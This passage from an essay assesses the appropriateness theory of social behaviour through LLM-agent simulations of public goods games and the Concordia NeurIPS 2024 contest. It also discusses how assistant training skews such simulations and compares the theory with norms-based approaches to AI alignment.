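Agents with only personas and questions about others were too generous in the basic game, and their contributions didn't decline over time as people's did. Asking about emotions made the match worse. Agents matched people best when a prompt told them to focus on "selfishly maximizing" their own earnings. They reproduced five of the six patterns Cross and colleagues were looking for, while agents without the prompt reproduced three. But adding exclusion still increased their contributions by only 5.4 points, compared with 13.1 for people.

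This is awkward for a theory that rejects maximisation, because the missing component was a question from rational choice. A selfish player has good reason to cooperate when others can exclude him. If everyone else contributes fully, he earns 25 points in that round by keeping his points and 20 by contributing them. But if the others then exclude him from the next round, he loses the 20 he could have earned there. So he does better by contributing if keeping his points would raise his chance of exclusion by more than 25 percentage points.

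Supporters of the theory could reply that the instruction to maximise is just another sentence in the agent's context, like the goal of quarterly profits. But the researchers added that sentence after simpler agents had failed, much as an economist might add a term to a utility function.

Cross and colleagues also simulated conditions that the original experiments hadn't included. The share of agents that punished fell from 64.8 to 48.9 per cent when nobody else would find out. Contributions with gossip and exclusion rose from 35.8 to 38.2 points when agents could talk before each round. The researchers had not yet tested these forecasts on people. Earlier research would suggest the direction of both effects, so predicting their size would be a harder test.

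### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports on a contest at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference. The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. All the agents ran on the same small assistant model, an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams could change only the code around the model, such as the agent's memory and the questions it asked itself.

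The contest had five settings, in which friends chose a pub, merchants haggled, workers decided whether to strike, villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants played games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The final scenarios were new to the teams. Sometimes copies of an agent made up most of the group, and sometimes the agent was a newcomer among players who behaved differently, such as by being stubborn or cooperating only if others did.

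On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents scored 0.426 on average. Only five did significantly better than a baseline that Smith and colleagues call the "rational agent", and most did about as well or worse. The average agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

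The contest is weak evidence about whether people decide in the way the theory describes. The teams could use any decision procedure, no people took part in the simulations, and the scores measured cooperation, not similarity to people. Several participants also reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios, so they may have tailored their agents to those. But the results suggest that a small language model's knowledge of social life doesn't reliably lead it to follow conventions or discourage bad behaviour in an unfamiliar situation, and both are central to the theory.

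### Can the theory forecast behaviour?

Leibo and colleagues claim that their theory can reproduce all the behaviour that reward-based theories explain. This flexibility is also a weakness, because a modeller who can choose an agent's memories after seeing its decision can explain opposite decisions. If Ben refuses an offer of $2 out of $10, the modeller can say he remembers that people like him don't put up with insults. If he accepts, the modeller can say he remembers being short of money.

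Once a researcher has fixed the language model, the memories and the questions, a simulation gives definite probabilities that can turn out to be wrong. Cross and colleagues rejected several agents because their probabilities were wrong. These failures counted against those agents but not against the theory, because the researchers could always add another question.

The theory conjectures that groups tend to keep their established norms and that newcomers tend to adopt them. Game theorists would often expect the same, because nobody gains by being the only one to deviate from an equilibrium. The theory's claims about habit are riskier. According to Leibo and colleagues, repetition changes unspoken norms but reflection doesn't, and unspoken norms usually win when they conflict with explicit rules. Evidence that a good argument changes people's habits as quickly as practice does would count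 against the theory.

The selfish model made much more precise predictions, which is why Fehr and Gächter's results could refute it. The appropriateness theory gives numerical predictions only when combined with a language model, and they depend on which one is used, as they did for the two Claude models in the guessing game.

In the 2024 version, Leibo and colleagues argue that a theory can be judged only by its usefulness, and they don't claim to describe what people are "really" like. This answers the objection that the brain may not work like a language model. Forecasts are still needed, because a simulation that can't predict how people will respond to something new is of limited use for planning a policy or an experiment.

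### Is the theory simpler?

Leibo and colleagues argue that rational choice requires assuming both a mechanism that maximises utility and a utility function for every context, while their theory requires assuming only a mechanism that continues patterns. The comparison changes if the language model's parameters also count as assumptions. The version of Gemma used in the contest has 9 billion parameters, while Fehr and Schmidt's formula has two for each person. A language model's training text may also include descriptions of the behaviour that the theory is supposed to explain.

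The theory's defenders can reasonably reply that nobody adjusts those 9 billion numbers for each new experiment, whereas an economist may need a new utility function. People also need some knowledge of language and culture to understand an offer, so a complete theory of bargaining would have to include that knowledge. Leibo and his co-authors cite studies in which language models predicted activity in the brain's language areas. These support the idea that people predict words as they listen, but they don't show that people choose their actions in the same way.

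Simplicity is also a good reason to choose one theory over another only if both explain the evidence equally well. The simulations by Cross and colleagues don't yet meet that condition, because even their best agents showed less than half the spread of human behaviour.

### The assistant inside the simulation

The theory calls for a language model trained on a culture's writing. But the models in both tests, GPT-4o and the instruction-tuned Gemma, were further trained as assistants. Binz and colleagues found that such training tends to make models worse at predicting human choices. Some of GPT-4o's default behaviours appeared in the simulations. It always punished selfishness towards a stranger when it had no persona, and it contributed too much to the public good when it was not instructed to be selfish.

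The theory itself suggests that prompts may not fully correct these habits. Leibo and colleagues associate unspoken norms with what a model has learned in training and explicit norms with what is in its context. They argue that unspoken norms usually take precedence, and point out that further training changes a model's behaviour more reliably than a prompt does. By this reasoning, the politeness an assistant learned in training will often override the bad temper that a prompt gives Ben.

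Agents may also behave too much alike if their memories consist of a few lines of biography, as they did in the simulations by Cross and colleagues. The theory assumes that adults who share a culture and language have learned much the same patterns, so the differences between simulated people come mainly from their memories. Longer records might help, but Park and colleagues' two-hour interviews did not improve predictions of individual choices in economic games.

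Because Concordia keeps the language model separate from the other components, researchers could run the same agents on a base model and on its assistant version. Neither Cross and colleagues nor Smith and colleagues made this comparison. Smith and colleagues list using a single model as a limitation. They also attribute many of the agents' failures, including selfish decisions and losing track of goals, to the model, so assistant training doesn't explain all of them.

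### Norms for an assistant's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also puts norms ahead of preferences, but it is mainly about how AI systems should behave. It challenges the claims that people approximately maximise utility and that rational agents must do so. It also rejects two common aims for AI systems, satisfying one user's preferences and satisfying the combined preferences of many people.

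Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' criticism of rational choice overlaps with the appropriateness theory. People's mistakes follow patterns, so adding random noise to a maximiser isn't enough to model them. People may also have values that they can't rank on a single scale. If Ben has no idea how many dollars a friendship is worth, an ordinary utility function misrepresents him. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't abandon optimisation completely. One alternative they recommend is resource rationality, which treats people as making good use of limited time and attention.

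They propose that AI systems follow standards that fit their role, such as being a good general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in a system help negotiate its standards. IEAI (2026), an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, cites their work and reports that most widely deployed systems still equate following people's preferences with following their values.

Leibo and colleagues likewise want a comedy-writing assistant to behave differently from a customer-service representative. But they are suspicious of alignment as a goal because it may lead one group to impose its values on others. They think societies don't need shared objectives as long as they have ways to settle conflicts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want many systems with different standards instead of one that serves everybody's combined preferences. The two groups disagree mainly about the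 source of norms. Zhi-Xuan's group wants people to agree on them, while Leibo's group emphasises precedent and sanctions, which can sustain a norm that nobody would have agreed to.

Gürcan and Challenger (2026), in *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, point out that a role name such as "caregiver" doesn't tell an agent how to handle a difficult trade-off. They propose personas that specify values, responsibilities and limits, along with separate records of norms and commitments. Their proposal is conceptual, and the evidence on personas is mixed. Personas made GPT-4o's punishment more varied in Concordia, but background interviews barely helped in Psych-201.

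The standards for a good assistant also differ from those for a good simulation. Suppose Ben asks an assistant to write a convincing lie to avoid paying for dinner. An assistant that served only his preferences would write it, while one that followed the norms of its role might help him tell Ann he is short of money. A simulated Ben, however, should tell the lie if the real Ben would.
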